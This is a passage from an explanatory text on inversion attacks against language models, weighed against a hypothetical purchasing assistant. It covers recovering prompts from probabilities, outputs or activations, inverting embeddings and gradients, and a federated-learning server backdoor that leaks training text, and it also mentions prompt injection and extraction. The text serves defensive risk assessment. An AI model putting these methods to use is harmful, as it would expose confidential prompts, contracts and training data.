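Before a language model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary (50,257 of them for OpenAI's GPT-2). The reader sees only the token that the software picked, but the prompt affects all the probabilities. If the prompt mentions steel brackets and the answer is "Yes", words to do with metalwork may still be slightly more probable than after a prompt about films. In 2023, Morris and colleagues trained a second language model to reconstruct prompts from such lists of probabilities.

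Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems*, applied the method to a system that resembles the purchasing assistant. When a user asks for a film, the software adds the user's age, gender and past ratings to the prompt before sending it to the model. The attacker doesn't have the model's weights, but he can submit invented users and see the probabilities the model returns. He builds a large set of practice prompts from public ratings and trains an inversion model on them. To attack a real user, he generates several candidate prompts, runs each through the recommender and keeps the one whose probabilities best match those for the real user.

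The attack recovered nearly 65 percent of the films or books in the users' histories and inferred age and gender correctly in 87 percent of cases. It worked even though such systems often answer only "Yes" or "No", and that text alone would reveal almost nothing. Its success depended heavily on how closely the practice prompts resembled the real ones, and an inversion model trained on general instructions did poorly. Alder could write plausible practice prompts about brackets, but it would also need the probabilities, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show. Some programming interfaces return them, so a company that builds its own help page should check that its software doesn't pass them on.

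### Recovering a prompt from the answer alone

An attacker who sees only the model's text output has much less information. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared existing methods on prompts given to Llama 2, an older open-weight model. The best of these recovered about 4 percent of users' prompts word for word. None recovered any system prompt exactly, even with answers to eight different questions.

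However, they often got the gist. One method's reconstructions of system prompts scored 91 out of 100 for similarity of meaning. The method used only the model's answers to ordinary questions, and it recovered far more of the wording than the average jailbreak in the same test. Training a model to refuse requests for its instructions doesn't help, because the attacker never asks for them. The gist may be enough for a competitor to copy a chatbot, but not for a supplier trying to learn a price, who needs the exact digits.

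The researchers' method scored about 5 points higher on average than the older ones on a 100-point scale of word overlap. It reuses the target model to turn a compressed version of that model's answers back into a prompt, so the attacker needs the model's weights. The researchers consider this requirement realistic because several developers publish the models behind their chat services. It is less realistic for the purchasing company, whose fine-tuned weights are private, although an attacker could try using the public model that the company fine-tuned.

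### Claims of exact recovery

Researchers claimed in 2025 and 2026 to have recovered some prompts exactly, but their attacks require access to the model's internals. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm called SODA that searches for the prompt behind a given output. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, too many to try one by one. SODA instead starts with a blend of every token at each position and runs it through the model. Using the model's weights, it calculates how to change the blend to bring the output closer to the given one. It then picks the token with the largest share of the blend at each position and checks whether the resulting prompt produces the given output.

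The following table shows how often SODA found the exact prompt in a test with a very small model and random prompts of up to three tokens.

| What the attacker sees for each token of output | One token of output | 100 tokens of output |
|---|---|---|
| The token alone | 0.7% | 16.7% |
| The score of the most probable token | 1.6% | 69.0% |
| The scores of the ten most probable tokens | 34.7% | 89.3% |
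| The scores of all tokens | 99.9% | 94.1% |

Text alone rarely identified even these tiny prompts, because different prompts can produce the same answer. A match on the full scores was reliable evidence, and Skapars and colleagues report no false positives.

The search quickly becomes less reliable as prompts get longer. On a model with three billion weights, SODA recovered 42 percent of random five-token prompts and none of the ten-token ones. Ordinary sentences were sometimes easier, and the longest it recovered had 17 tokens. From 5,000 synthetic messages containing personal details, it recovered 139 tokens of those details. This proves the attack is possible, but a prompt containing a contract could be thousands of tokens long.

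Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) avoid this limit with a method called SipIt, which works from the model's internal activations. They showed that different prompts produce different activations, so the activations identify the prompt. Skapars and colleagues explain that an attacker who sees the activations at every position can recover the tokens one at a time. For a ten-token prompt, the attacker would test at most about 500,000 candidates (10 × 50,257) instead of 10⁴⁷.

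This result is serious for anyone who relies on activations to hide text from an outside computer. Some systems split a large model between machines with different owners, and each machine passes its activations to the next. A confidential prompt may be exposed in such a system even though it never travels as words. But a supplier who reads an email from the purchasing assistant can't use this method, because the email doesn't contain the activations.

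### Turning embeddings back into text

Morris and colleagues also showed in 2023 how an attacker can recover text from its embedding. Their method, vec2text, starts with a guess at the text. It computes the guess's embedding, compares that with the target embedding, and revises the guess to bring the two closer. The attacker therefore needs a copy of the embeddings and a way to run the model that made them, but doesn't need access to the assistant.

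The risk to the purchasing company depends on where it keeps its index. An administrator may lock the contract archive carefully but leave a backup of the index with a search provider, assuming that nobody else can interpret the numbers. Names and subjects are probably easier to recover than exact prices, because changing 4.10 to 4.20 hardly alters what a sentence is about. But a list of suppliers and products would still be valuable to a competitor.

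### Training text from shared gradients

Federated learning lets companies train a model together without showing each other their records. Each company trains a copy on its own computers and sends only the changes to a central server, which averages them into a shared model. Those changes come from gradients, which can reveal the training text used to compute them.

In the simplest case, an attacker who sees a model's training gradients can recover its input by division. For example, a neuron might receive the numbers 0.2, −0.5 and 0.7 from a word's embedding. It multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and passes on the result. If the gradient of the training loss with respect to that result is 3, the gradient for the bias is also 3, and the gradient for each weight is 3 times its input, or 0.6, −1.5 and 2.1. The attacker can divide the weight gradients by the bias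 gradient to get the original numbers back exactly, then look up which word they belong to.

Real training runs process many texts at once, and their gradients add up in the same neurons, so a single division no longer recovers a text. Attackers can instead start with a dummy text, compute the gradients it produces, and adjust it until those gradients match the real ones. This works better for images than for text, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a word entirely. Attacks on text also tended to find the right words in the wrong order.

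*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that recovers training text from gradients by alternating between two searches, one for the words and one for their order. The attack also works despite dropout, a common training method that switches off random parts of the network, which distorts the gradients. It recovered up to 92.9 percent of the training data, and it still worked when the model processed 128 texts at once or when the researchers added noise to the gradients. They tested it on BERT and RoBERTa, older models mostly used to classify text, but think models that generate text are easier to attack.

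In the usual version of this attack, the server follows the rules and only studies what it receives. *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dishonest server that plants a weakness beforehand. Participants usually train only a small adapter, starting from a version the server sends them. In the attack, called NeuroImprint, the server prepares this adapter so that each training text activates its own neuron and no neuron changes more than once. The texts then leave separate traces that the server can turn back into embeddings and words. The next part of the model cancels the adapter's effect on the output, so the participants don't see any loss of quality.

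NeuroImprint reconstructed 59 to 79 percent of the fine-tuning texts across four language models, and the reconstructions were close in meaning to the originals. Shi and colleagues designed it to work in one round of training, even when encryption lets the server see only the sum of all the participants' changes. The server needs some public text that resembles the private records, and the participants have to accept an adapter prepared by the server. If the purchasing company joined other manufacturers to train a shared negotiation model, it would have to trust whoever ran the server almost as much as if it had given them its emails.

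### What the purchasing assistant exposes

The last column of this table assumes that the attacker can only type questions into an ordinary chat window and read the answers.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it yields | Does it apply to the purchasing assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring an attribute | Predictions, known facts about the target and some idea of the general pattern | A probable value, often no more accurate for people in the data | Partly, if he can ask for estimates |
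| Reconstructing a face | A confidence score for each name | An image typical of that name | No |
| Recovering a prompt from text | One or more answers; some methods also need the weights | The gist, but seldom the exact wording | Yes, with weak results |
| Recovering a prompt from probabilities | Next-token probabilities and many practice queries | Many details from prompts of a familiar type | Only if the service reveals probabilities |
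| Searching for the exact prompt | Weights, and preferably probabilities | Short prompts word for word | No |
| Recovering a prompt from activations | Weights and internal activations | The exact prompt | No |
| Inverting embeddings | Stored embeddings and the model that made them | Text close to the original | No, but a stolen index would allow it |
| Inverting gradients | Gradients and the model in training | Much of the training text | No |
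| Planting a weakness in joint training | Control of the adapter that participants train | 59 to 79 percent of the training texts in tests | No |

Inversion adds little to the risk from prompt injection and extraction when the attacker is an outsider who sees only text. A successful injection gets Alder the current contract, and extraction may produce an email from the training data. Inversion would at best tell Alder roughly what the assistant had in its context, or produce an estimate of Birch's price that Alder might have made from its own knowledge of the market. A buyer at the chat window could try to recover the system prompt, but he can already read the contracts.

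Text inversion exposes a weakness in filters that search outgoing messages for secrets. If the assistant reads Birch's contract before it writes to Alder, the price may affect how firmly the email asks for a discount, even if no number appears in it. A filter would let that email through, but Costa and colleagues' labels would block it. One price in a long context probably leaves too faint a trace in one email for present methods to recover, so this weakness is a reason to prefer labels only where the company already needs them.

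The risk is much larger for a company that lets other parties handle the numbers its models produce. Publishing fine-tuned weights, storing an index with an outside provider, or joining a federated training project can expose confidential text even if nobody sends the model a hostile offer or a clever question. The company can avoid most of this risk by showing users only text, guarding its weights and index as closely as its contracts, and training on its own computers.
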